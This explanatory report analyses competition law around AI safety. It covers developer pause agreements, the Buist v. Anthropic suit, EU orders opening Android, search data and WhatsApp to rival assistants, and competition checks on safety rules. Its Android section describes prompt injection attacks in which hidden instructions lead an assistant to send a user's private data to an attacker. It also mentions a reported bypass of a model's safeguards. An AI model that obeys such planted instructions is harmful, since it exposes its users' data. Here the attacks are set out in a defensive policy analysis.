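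In the EU and the UK, telling a rival about future products can be a restriction by object. The developers could probably avoid this by using testers who have no contact with the staff planning products. If the authority still found a restriction, the developers would have to satisfy the four conditions, and would have most trouble showing that testing by a rival was indispensable. AISI could help settle that by comparing the faults rivals find with those independent evaluators find.

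An agreement among AI developers to stop training larger models for six months would probably fail early in a US antitrust case. Felstead warns that a court may treat a formal pause as a limit on output and hold it illegal per se, without considering the developers' evidence of danger. The developers' best reply is that they would keep selling their existing models to anyone who wanted them.

If this persuaded the judge to use the rule of reason, the plaintiff could show at the first step that customers were waiting longer for better models. The developers could not answer that competition makes AI dangerous, because *Professional Engineers* rules out that defense. They could argue instead that customers would eventually get a safer product. The plaintiff would point out that each developer could have asked CAISI for advice and paused on its own.

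In the EU, Article 101(1) specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development", as the German carmakers' agreement did. The Commission would therefore probably call the pause a restriction by object, but it would still have to consider the developers' evidence under Article 101(3). The CMA would do the same under section 9.

| Condition | Developers' best argument | Main weakness | What a safety body could establish |
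|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement or progress | Time to fix dangerous behaviour makes the next models safer | Waiting achieves nothing unless they use the time well | How dangerous larger models are likely to be, and what six months of work would change |
| Fair share for consumers | Customers would also suffer in a major cyberattack | Much of the benefit goes to people outside the market | Who would be harmed, and how badly |
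| Indispensability | No developer will wait alone | A shorter or narrower pause might be enough | The least restrictive pause that would work |
| Remaining competition | They still compete on price and existing models | Nobody in the agreement is racing to build a better model | Whether outsiders could build equally capable models within six months |

The first and last conditions are hard to satisfy together. A pause reduces the danger more if every leading developer joins, but then less competition remains. The washing-machine makers held most of the market but satisfied both conditions because they still competed on price, brand and design. For AI customers, the capability of the next model may matter more than any of these.

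Rough figures show how much could depend on a safety body's estimate. Suppose 20 million British customers would each value access to larger models at £2 a month, so a six-month pause would cost them £240 million. Suppose the pause would also make a cyberattack causing £50 billion of damage less likely. If the CMA counted the benefits to everyone, the pause would break even if it reduced the chance of an attack by about half a percentage point. If the CMA counted only the benefits to customers, who would bear half of the damage, the reduction would have to be about one percentage point. AISI might not be able to estimate the risk that precisely, but the CMA would have even less basis for doing so.

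None of the three systems guarantees that the decision-maker will hear from a safety body. The EU's duty of sincere cooperation would help only if the case depended on the AI Act, and the CMA can choose whether to ask AISI. An American judge would mainly hear from experts hired by the two sides, though the Justice Department could submit a statement that drew on CAISI's work.

### If a government orders the pause

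If a law required each developer to pause, obeying it would not be an agreement between them. They would also no longer have to prove that the pause was worthwhile, because the legislature would have decided that or told a regulator to decide it. But the law would protect only the pause it required. If it required six months and the developers agreed among themselves to extend the pause to twelve, the second six months would be an ordinary agreement between competitors.

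The order might also come from an American state. An article in ProMarket argues that states can facilitate an AI slowdown without the federal government. Under a doctrine dating from 1943, federal antitrust law does not stop a state from replacing competition with regulation. If the state leaves some decisions to private companies, it must set out its policy clearly and actively supervise what they do.

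In 2015 the Supreme Court denied this protection to North Carolina's dental board, which had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The board was a state agency, but most of its members were practising dentists and no neutral official supervised it. California could probably order a pause and have its own officials set and review the terms, but it could not simply invite the developers to write them.

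EU law limits national governments in a similar way. Italy had set minimum charges for road haulage, on the theory that underpaid hauliers would neglect safety. The figures came from a body made up mainly of representatives of hauliers and their customers. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that EU competition law did not allow the charges. Italy had not shown that they made roads safer, and other rules, such as those on drivers' hours, already protected safety more directly. A member state that let AI developers set the length of a pause could face the same objection.

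The UK has the simplest procedure. The Competition Act exempts agreements that companies make to comply with a legal requirement. Ministers can also exempt an agreement by order for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They used this power in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate during the pandemic. Using it for an AI pause would move the decision from the CMA to ministers, who could ask AISI for advice but would not have to publish it.

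### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. No government had ordered a slowdown by then. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paid subscribers across the country. They claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow down, which would make a subscription worth less.

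The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They also don't object to the companies asking for an exemption, although the Republican senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would grant one. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. The two sides therefore seem to agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whether competitors may respond together.

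The plaintiffs must first show that there was an agreement. They say it began to form by July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. That statement asked the government to support a global effort, so it may count as protected lobbying. The plaintiffs also rely on the public replies to Amodei's essay, including one from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Stan reports that their complaint cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

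The Supreme Court's 2007 ruling in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* shows why this may not be enough. Telephone and internet subscribers, relying partly on a chief executive's public remarks, had accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to stay out, and the complaint did not make an agreement plausible. The AI plaintiffs have stronger material, since Amodei proposed coordination openly and OpenAI later confirmed that it was working with two rivals on safety. But the AI companies can say they endorsed an idea without promising to slow down, and that their joint work did not cover the pace of development.

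If nobody accepted Amodei's proposal, the consumers have no case under section 1, but the FTC might have one under its own act. It has treated invitations to collude as unfair methods of competition even when no rival accepted. In 2006, for example, it brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. Valassis's chief executive had described on a call with investors how the company would stop a price war if its rival did. Only the FTC can bring that kind of claim under the act.

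Harm may be harder to prove than agreement. To win damages, the subscribers must show that they paid for a worse product than they would otherwise have had, which means estimating how fast the four companies would have improved their models without the alleged agreement. They sued before a slowdown could have affected anyone much. They may have a better chance of winning an injunction, which requires them to show only a threat of harm. They could cite OpenAI's decision on 28 September to halt GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI attributed the halt to its own safety tests, which suggests that it acted independently.

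The case seems to have produced no ruling by early December. The first important ruling will probably be on whether to dismiss it. If the judge finds no plausible agreement, the case will end without settling whether a real pause would be lawful. If the judge lets it continue, the plaintiffs will be able to demand internal emails and meeting notes, but they will still have to prove their case.

A later ruling on which test applies would matter more. If the judge chose the per se rule, other developers would know they could not defend a similar pause on safety grounds in that court. Under the rule of reason, the judge might have to decide whether safer models count as a benefit to competition. Neither ruling would bind other American courts unless an appeals court or the Supreme Court adopted it. DG COMP and the CMA would still apply their own four conditions.

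## Who decides when opening a system to rivals is said to be unsafe?

The four consumers in *Buist* object to companies jointly holding back. A dominant company can also hinder its rivals on its own by denying them a system or data they need, and it may say that access would be unsafe. That claim is hard to judge because the company usually knows the most about the system and gains the most from keeping it closed.

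In three disputes of this kind in 2026, the European Commission itself ruled on the company's objection. It told Google to open features of its Android phone software to rival AI assistants, and to share search data with rival search engines and chatbots. It also ordered Meta to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp.

### What the company has to prove

In ordinary EU competition law, a dominant company can defend its conduct by proving an objective justification, such as safety. The toolmaker Hilti tried this defence after making it hard for customers to use other makers' nails in its nail guns, claiming that those nails were dangerous. An EU court rejected the defence in 1991 because Britain already had product safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and it was not for a dominant company to drive out products it considered unsafe. Hilti had never asked those authorities to act. A company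 that has already reported a danger to the responsible safety body should therefore be more convincing than one that first mentions it in a competition case.

The DMA has a narrower test. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the operating system features that its own services use. According to the text quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the gatekeeper may still take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the system's integrity if it justifies them.

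Suppose Google refused to let any rival assistant operate other apps, because a hijacked assistant could empty a user's bank account. The refusal would not be strictly necessary if a confirmation screen before each payment would prevent the theft. Requiring confirmation before every action, even dimming the display, would probably be disproportionate. In either case Google would have to supply the evidence, and the Commission would not have to prove that access was safe.

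The exception mentions integrity but not security or privacy. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission concluded that the omission was deliberate, because the legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications and rejected them. The DMA's article on messaging services supports this reading, since it lists integrity, security and privacy separately. The Commission also said that a gatekeeper could not refuse access merely because it did not trust other companies, since nobody else can verify whether it trusts them.

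This distinction works better for headphones than for AI agents. An assistant could leak a user's emails without altering the operating system, so on a strict reading the leak would not threaten the system's integrity. The EU's data protection law would still apply to the assistant, as would its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. But as adopted, the Act's main requirements apply only from 11 December 2027, about four months after rivals are due to get most of the Android features.

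### Rival assistants on Android

About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Many of the features that make an assistant useful on these phones have been almost exclusive to Gemini, Google's own assistant. The Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify what Google had to share, and adopted its final decision on 16 July. The decision covers 11 features:

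| What a rival assistant will be able to do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|
| Start when the user holds down the home button | No |
| Start when the user says its name, even with the screen off | No |
| Search data that other apps store on the phone | Yes |
| Use the screen, location and other context to offer suggestions unasked | Yes |
| Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
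| Carry out tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Operate other apps in the background by imitating the user | Yes |
| Change the phone's settings | Yes |
| Use AI models already installed on the phone | No |
| Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Keep working in the background | No |

Google objected that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass hardware safeguards and risk a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Apple (2026) gave the most detailed public version of this objection in its response to the Commission's April draft. Apple has an interest in the outcome because the Commission could try to apply similar measures to the iPhone.

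Apple worried most about prompt injection, an attack using hidden instructions that the DRCF had also warned about. An assistant able to read the screen and operate other apps might obey those instructions and send private data to the attacker. A malicious assistant could also place a fake login box over a banking app. Apple argued that the draft relied almost entirely on users to prevent such attacks by refusing consent, and cited a survey of 205 people in which 90% gave AI agents more permissions than the agents needed.

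The evidence on consent is persuasive, but some of Apple's other examples support its case less well. In 2017 a Burger King advertisement said "OK Google" and set off viewers' Google Home speakers. In 2026 researchers described flaws in Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Vertex AI that could expose data. Very large companies made all of these products, so attackers can exploit an assistant whoever makes it. The Commission's decision should depend on how much risk rival assistants would add to the risk that Gemini already poses.

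The Commission let Google restrict the five most sensitive features to assistants that meet standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google must publish draft terms for this certification by 1 February 2027, consult the Commission and other companies, and publish the final terms by 1 May. A small developer that applied on 3 May should have an answer by 31 May. Google must make most of the features available by 1 August 2027, but it has another year to let users have several assistants listening for their names at the same time.

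Google will therefore make most of the individual safety judgements. According to Wolters Kluwer, it can certify assistants itself or approve an outside body to do so. It can also revoke certificates and appoint the body that hears appeals. Google can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could seriously and immediately harm users. The conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, so Google should find it hard to impose a requirement on rivals that Gemini could not meet.

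According to the article, this is hard to reconcile with the Apple decision, in which the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper choose who benefits from the law. The article adds that conditions such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" are too vague to test automatically. The Commission will therefore have to examine Google's decisions one by one, and outsiders will find it harder to help because Google has to publish fewer progress reports than the draft required. The most likely explanation, according to the article, is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case. If so, the security objection had some effect on the Commission's decision about Google.

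The certification scheme also leaves out live input from the microphone, camera and screen, which a dishonest app could use to spy on users. Rivals will get this input under the same user consent rules as Google, so Apple's evidence that people consent too easily applies fully here. Google could still add its own protections, but it would have to justify them under the integrity test.

Outside experts disagreed about how much access to require. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a working paper published by the think tank Bruegel in July 2026, called the draft measures "substantive and well-targeted". EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) proposed open access to ordinary app functions, but deep system access only for products certified under the Cyber Resilience Act. The final decision also has two levels of access, but Google will write the conditions for the higher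 level, whereas EPICENTER would have used a public standard.

### Who advised the Commission on Android

The Commission says its engineers held many technical meetings with Google's, and it heard from other companies and consulted the public. It does not name a cybersecurity agency or the AI Office among those it consulted. Apple said it saw no sign that the Commission had involved the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, or the European Data Protection Board, although Apple and others had repeatedly asked it to.

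Apple also complained that the DMA's High-Level Group, whose joint paper on AI had left out developers' duties on dangerous capabilities, seemed to have played no meaningful part. The group would not have filled the gap by itself. Apple described ENISA as a member, but Article 40 does not list it among the group's networks.

The AI Office may have had some informal influence on the draft measures, because its parent department announced them jointly with DG COMP (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android*, 2026). Any advice the Office's staff gave on the risks of AI agents is not public.

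Outsiders had little time to contribute, because the DMA gives the Commission six months for such proceedings and the draft was open for comment for 16 days. On 1 May, during those 16 days, cybersecurity agencies from several countries, including Australia, Britain and the United States, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advised organizations to isolate AI agents and limit what the agents can do while running. The guidance was not about Android, but the Commission could draw on it as relevant public advice even without a formal consultation.

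On 28 September, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the case was still pending in early December. The decision's deadlines continue to apply unless the court suspends them. EU judges check whether the Commission's facts are accurate, its evidence is complete and its conclusions follow, but they do not usually replace its technical assessment with their own. A published opinion from ENISA would have made the decision easier to defend on those three points, or might have led the Commission to change it.

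### Google's search data

The second decision of 16 July requires Google to anonymize and share the data it uses to improve its search engine. Providers of chatbots that offer search can also receive the data. According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), recipients will get daily records and locations down to small statistical regions, at prices based on cost.

The objection here is mainly about privacy. Google says the decision would make it share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). Someone who searches for a rare disease and a street in a small town may be identifiable even with their name removed. Google wanted to remove more than 90% of unique queries. But rivals need unusual queries most, because they already have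 plenty of data on common ones, so the strongest privacy protection would also have removed much of the data's value.

The European Commission developed its anonymization method with internal and external privacy experts, according to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). It also followed draft guidelines it had written with the European Data Protection Board. It can change the method later, for example if an independent evaluation finds a weakness.

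This is much clearer evidence of expert advice than the Commission has given for Android. One reason may be that Europe has a long-established network of data protection regulators, and that competition authorities have had a legal duty to cooperate with them since the *Meta* judgment. No court has yet spelled out an equivalent duty to consult ENISA about the security of an operating system.

Google also makes the first judgement about security, since it may assess whether a recipient poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks before sharing any data. This is sensible because hackers could steal the data from a careless recipient, but it also lets Google judge the competitors that most want the data. If Google used the assessment to turn away a well-protected rival, the Commission could open a separate case and fine Google for failing to comply with the DMA.

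Sharing is due to begin in January 2027. Google has also challenged this decision and asked the court to suspend it in the meantime (The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026)). The court seems not to have ruled on the suspension by early December.

To win a suspension, Google has to show that it has a serious case and that waiting for the full judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. Its warning of "irreversible harm", reported in Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026), fits that test. Google has a point, because nobody can reliably recall data once a rival has copied it, whereas Google could block a faulty assistant with an Android update. But the court generally looks for harm to the company requesting the suspension, and considers harm to users mainly later, when it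 weighs the interests on both sides.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The WhatsApp case is an ordinary competition investigation under Article 102, so the integrity test in the DMA does not apply. Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms, which excluded rival AI assistants but not Meta's own. It later offered to readmit the rivals for a fee. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while it investigates, until June 2029 at the latest (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

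The Commission can issue such a temporary order if it finds an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Ribera, the competition commissioner, said that Meta's fee was too high for rivals to sustain and that they could be forced out of a fast-growing market before the investigation ended.

Meta's objections had little to do with safety. In public, it complained that some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product for free, and it promised to appeal. It also told the Commission that technical pressures justified the exclusion. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected that argument.

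Neither account of the order mentions advice from a cybersecurity or safety body. The objection was about cost and technical strain, so such a body would have had little to assess. The order also carried less risk than the Android decision because it restored an earlier arrangement. If rival chatbots had caused security problems on WhatsApp under that arrangement, Meta could have produced records of them.

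### Independent technical experts

Appointed experts can inspect a company's systems to judge a security claim without relying on the company. When Microsoft settled its antitrust case with the US government, the court's 2002 judgment required it to disclose how other companies' software could work with Windows. A technical committee of three software experts helped to enforce the judgment. Microsoft chose one, the government side chose another, and those two chose the third. The committee could read Microsoft's source code, and Microsoft paid for its work.

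That judgment had its own security exception. Microsoft did not have to disclose details that would compromise particular security systems, such as antivirus or encryption software, or anything that a government agency had lawfully ordered it to withhold. The exemption for government orders is a useful model for AI because an agency with the right powers could block a dangerous disclosure without taking over the competition case, though at present CAISI could only advise.

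The Commission tried something similar in its own Microsoft case, but in 2007 an EU court stopped part of it, holding that the Commission could not make Microsoft pay for an outside trustee or give the trustee independent powers of investigation. Article 26 of the DMA has since provided a clearer basis for outside help, letting the Commission appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor a gatekeeper.

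The Commission could use this power for Android. Suppose Google refuses to certify a French assistant because it failed a prompt injection test. A competition lawyer could not tell from the documents whether the refusal was justified, but experts appointed by the Commission could run the same test on Gemini. The refusal would look like discrimination if both assistants failed at about the same rate, but Google would have a good reason if the French one failed five times as often.

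### Whether an access order could spread a dangerous capability

A competition authority that has heard many weak security objections may also wrongly dismiss a sound one, and order a company to share something that helps people carry out attacks. None of the three cases shows this happening.

The WhatsApp order gives existing chatbots another way to reach users. The search decision spreads data, which could harm people's privacy but would not show anyone how to build a weapon. The Android decision comes closest to spreading dangerous capabilities, because rivals will get equal use of AI models installed on the phone. Apple complained that the draft gave Google no way to block bad actors from these models, but they are small enough to run on a phone and Google already makes them available to other companies. Google does not have to hand over its most capable models. The main danger on Android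 is that someone hijacks an assistant and steals from its user. Nobody can yet measure how often that will happen, because the features are not due until August 2027.

A harder case would involve a model that its developer restricts because of what it can do, such as the one in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A security company outside the project might ask the Commission to order access, saying it could not compete without the model. DG COMP could judge whether the company had alternatives, but it would need specialists to assess whether the company could keep the model away from criminals.

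The form of access would matter as much as the decision to grant it. If the company used the model through Anthropic's servers, Anthropic could watch for misuse and cut off the company's access. If the company received a copy of the model, a single theft could give attackers permanent possession of it, which the Commission cannot undo. The Commission can correct a wrong refusal by ordering access a year later, although a year's competition would be lost.

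EU law would give the AI Office some say if Anthropic argued that an order to open its system to rivals would make it break its AI Act duty to protect the model against theft. Under *Meta*, a national competition authority would have to consult the Office first. DG COMP would consult the Office internally, as it could have done on Android, and would not have to publish the advice.

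## Should safety rules be checked for their effect on competition?

A safety rule can make a market less competitive. If a government required £5 million of tests before the release of any advanced model, a developer that spends £5 billion a year would use 0.1% of its annual spending on them, but a start-up with £25 million would use a fifth of its money. Some competition officials therefore want governments to consider these effects before making a rule, and a competition authority could have a formal say at that point.

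In its April 2024 update, the CMA identified a risk of "chilling effects on competition" if AI rules were so burdensome that only larger firms could comply. It endorsed a House of Lords committee's proposal to make "market competition" an explicit aim of the government's AI policy, but did not ask for a power to block safety rules.

Data protection provides some evidence for this worry. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied websites that had to obey the EU's GDPR from May 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, and the market for those suppliers had become 17% more concentrated. The effect faded later that year. Choosing a website's suppliers is very different from testing a model, so the figures are little help in estimating how large the effect would be in AI. But they do show that a rule can favour large companies even when it isn't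 about market structure.

### What the Lords asked for and what the government answered

The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) suggested safeguards beyond an "explicit aim", which could be written into a strategy document and then ignored. It warned that officials who depend on industry for expertise may come to see the subject as the industry does. The safeguards included measuring how new policies and standards affect competition, having critics systematically challenge draft policies, and publishing proposed technical standards for consultation.

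Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, replied in April 2024 by pointing to a bill that would give the CMA new powers over digital markets (Donelan, 2024). Those powers would let the CMA act against companies, whereas the committee had asked how the government would check its own rules. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote back to repeat the request, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs*.

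In her second reply, on 16 May, Donelan (2024) said that promoting competition and innovation was already a core objective of the government's plan for digital regulation. Before legislating on AI, the government would consider whether new measures would "unduly dampen innovation and competition". Donelan thus accepted much of the principle, but ministers would make the assessment, with no formal role for the CMA.

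The prime minister called an election six days later. Stowell put the proposal to the new Labour government in a Lords debate that November, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). Labour had promised legislation on the most powerful models but seems not to have published an AI bill. No consultation since then appears to have offered the CMA a formal say. The next opportunity may be the amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, because the government plans to consult on the detailed rules.

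The CMA can, without being asked, publish a recommendation to ministers about how proposed legislation would affect competition. It used this power, which comes from section 7 of the Enterprise Act 2002, for a bill on bus services in 2016. Ministers can ignore the recommendation. The CMA also publishes guidance for departments that want to do the assessment themselves. Under this guidance, departments check whether a measure would limit the number or range of suppliers, their ability or incentive to compete, or the choices and information available to customers.

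A rule requiring every developer to use one of three approved testing companies would raise the first two concerns, since a start-up might wait months for a slot while larger customers went first. The CMA could suggest approving more testers, but AISI would have to say whether enough competent ones exist.

### Banking as a test case

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, is Britain's safety regulator for banks and insurers. It tries to keep them from failing, mainly by making them hold enough capital to absorb losses. Since March 2014 it has also had a secondary objective of "facilitating effective competition" in the markets it regulates, according to the PRA's *Our secondary objectives*.

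The duty is secondary. It applies when the PRA is acting to advance its main objectives, and only "so far as reasonably possible". If two rules would make banks equally safe, the PRA should choose the one that is better for competition, but it may not make banks less safe to increase competition. An AI regulator with the same duty might let small developers use a government laboratory for their tests, provided the tests were as good as those the large developers ran themselves.

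The PRA must also consult the FCA before making a rule. Promoting competition is one of the FCA's main objectives, and it can enforce competition law in finance. The PRA must then normally publish a draft with an analysis of costs and benefits. The duty to consult the FCA is probably the closest Britain comes to giving a competition authority a formal say before a safety rule is made, although the PRA still decides.

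Sections 140A to 140H of the Financial Services and Markets Act give the CMA a separate power. Section 140B, *Advice about effect of regulating provision or practice*, lets it advise the PRA or the FCA about the effect of their rules and practices. The CMA may act when it thinks a rule, or several rules together, may prevent, restrict or distort competition. It can also point out a market problem that a new rule could solve, so its advice need not be to regulate less. Under the act's *Rules and Guidance* (2019), it must first consult the regulator concerned. While deciding whether to advise, it can use some of its powers to demand information, under the chapter on *Competition scrutiny* (2021).

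The regulator then has 90 days to publish a response with its reasons. If the CMA is still dissatisfied, it can take the matter to the Treasury, which can direct the regulator to act. A minister therefore settles the dispute, and the public can see what each side argued. There is little public evidence that the CMA has ever used this power. The secondary objective and informal contact may have made it unnecessary, or the CMA may prefer not to quarrel with the Bank of England.

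### What the competition objective changed

The regulators' review of July 2014 counted five new banks authorized in the PRA's first year, and the total had passed two dozen by the early 2020s. But most of that first year came before the secondary objective took effect. The objective may have sustained reforms that the regulators had already begun in 2013, when they lowered the initial capital requirements for new banks and simplified the application process under political pressure after the financial crisis.

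The effect on the market was modest. The FCA found that the largest banks' share of personal current accounts fell from 68% in 2018 to 64% in 2021, while new digital banks grew quickly. Phone apps and a service that makes it easier to switch accounts probably contributed too.

Capital rules for mortgages give clearer evidence of the objective's effect. Large banks could use their own models to estimate loan risk, which often gave the safest mortgages a risk weight below 10%. Small banks generally had to use a standard 35%. If a bank needed capital worth 10% of its risk-weighted loans, a safe £200,000 mortgage required £7,000 of capital at a small bank and less than £2,000 at a large one. The rule existed for safety, but it made small banks' safest loans more expensive.

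In 2017 the PRA, citing its competition objective, changed how it set additional capital requirements so that it could require less capital where the standard weights overstated a small bank's risk. It has since written simpler rules for smaller domestic banks, and the capital part is due to start in January 2027. These are real changes, but the mortgage problem had existed for years before the PRA addressed it, and the simpler rules will have taken most of another decade.

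A newer aim can also draw attention away from a secondary one. In 2023 Parliament gave the PRA another secondary objective, to help the British economy grow and compete internationally. International competitiveness is different from competition, because a government might help a British bank abroad by protecting it from rivals at home. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) now publishes measurements for the growth objective, and its head, Woods (2026), wrote to a Lords committee in June about progress on it. If ministers made competition an explicit aim of AI policy, the wish to attract AI companies could crowd it out in the same way.

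### Where the comparison with AI fails

The PRA can relax some rules for small banks because a small bank's failure usually does limited damage. Deposit insurance protects most of its customers, and the Bank of England can close or sell it over a weekend. A small AI developer can still do serious damage. If it releases a model that helps people attack power stations, the damage depends on what the model can do, and nobody can recall copies that users have downloaded.

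Banking regulators also have decades of data on defaults, so the PRA can estimate whether 35% is too high for a safe mortgage. AISI has no comparable record of AI disasters, so it will often be unable to say that two rules are equally safe. A secondary objective has most effect when they are.

The most basic difference is that the PRA makes binding rules and AISI does not. If AISI had a competition objective, it would have to consider competition in its advice, but the CMA would have no AISI rules to review. If Parliament instead gave ministers the power to make AI rules, the duty to consult and reply would have to apply to ministers. The EU is closer to the banking model because its AI Office already enforces rules, though DG COMP would comment on them only through the Commission's internal consultation.

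### The American process of 2026

The US government set up its main process for checking advanced models without any visible review of its effect on competition. President Trump had refused to sign an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS. The final order gave the government up to 30 days to examine a model, less than some in the industry had expected. Trump was concerned with competition between countries, but a process that helps America's lead could still harm smaller American developers.

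Under the order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials write a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access. The order says that none of this authorizes a mandatory licence.

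The choice of trusted partners affects competition. A security company that receives a powerful model a month early can repair its customers' software, and advertise the fact, before its rivals have seen the model. Officials may have good security reasons to choose one company over another, but the order does not require them to consider the companies they exclude.

Ten days after the order, the government acted outside the voluntary process. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not separate users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no specific details of the danger. It understood that officials had learned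 of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass.

The administration blamed Anthropic, and a senior official said the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government lifted the controls at the end of June, and Fable returned on 1 July (Addington (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*). *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards, and argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

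Anthropic's rivals could therefore keep selling comparable models for the 19 days that its own were unavailable. If Anthropic was right about the flaws, the order moved customers to its competitors without making anyone much safer, but if the official was right, treating Anthropic differently was justified. A competition authority could not have assessed the flaws, but it could have asked why the restriction applied to only one company.

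It might also have asked who raised the concern. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that a report from Amazon apparently prompted the decision. Amazon develops its own models but is also a large investor in Anthropic, so it had reasons to welcome the withdrawal and to regret it.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a wider release on 8 July. From this, Adam Conner argues that the government now runs a licensing system in practice. He made the case in Lawfare (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*) and in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by his employer, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He accepts that no single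 step created a licence, but says a company that has just watched the government disable a rival's product will treat the next request as an order.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the political right, reaches much the same conclusion. The argument is persuasive about the effect on companies, though "licensing" may make the process sound more open and predictable than it is. An applicant for an ordinary licence knows the standard, the deadline and how to appeal. But the August framework is secret, and the export control act exempts these decisions from most of the law that lets people comment on agency rules and challenge them in court.

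Even the legal basis for the June controls is uncertain. Egan, a former government lawyer, called them "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the administration had itself, in 2025, rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the export control list.

The main danger to competition is unequal treatment. Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving that of a competitor, perhaps one he had invested in. Conner offers no evidence that this has happened. OpenAI's model was also delayed, by 12 days, which is some evidence against the idea that the government was favouring Anthropic's largest rival.

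Neither the FTC nor the Antitrust Division seems to have had a role in any of this. The June order gives tasks to the Treasury, the defence and homeland security departments and others, and requires consultation with the Commerce Department's standards institute, CAISI's parent. It names neither competition authority, and mentions the Attorney General only in an instruction to prosecute computer crime. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in consultation with the White House's science and cyber offices, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. The order does allow coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate", and the framework is secret, so outsiders cannot rule out an informal conversation.

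The omission is odd because Trump himself had ordered a competition review of regulation a year earlier. In April 2025 he told agencies to work with the FTC's chairman and the Attorney General to find regulations that create monopolies or unnecessary barriers to entry, so that the government could rescind or change them. That review covered only formal regulations, so it excludes a voluntary framework and a letter to one company, even if they affect competition more than many regulations do. Ferguson can raise competition concerns in the task force he co-chairs, which also oversees the White House accord, but he isn't required to give advice or to publish any he gives.

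### Whether a check would come too late

The safety objection is that checking a rule's effect on competition takes too long. If the weakness in Fable had been as serious as the administration believed, a twelve-week consultation on competition would have left it open to attackers all summer. Companies could also use the consultation to lobby against a rule they disliked, citing a competition authority's doubts as their best evidence.

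Compulsory competition checks can be slow. From 1970, the US nuclear safety regulator had to send applications for commercial reactor licences to the Attorney General, who had up to 180 days to give antitrust advice. The regulator could refuse a licence or attach conditions on competition grounds. Congress ended the requirement for new applications in 2005. The delay was tolerable because a reactor took years to license and build, but a 180-day check would make no sense for an AI model that the government has 30 days to examine.

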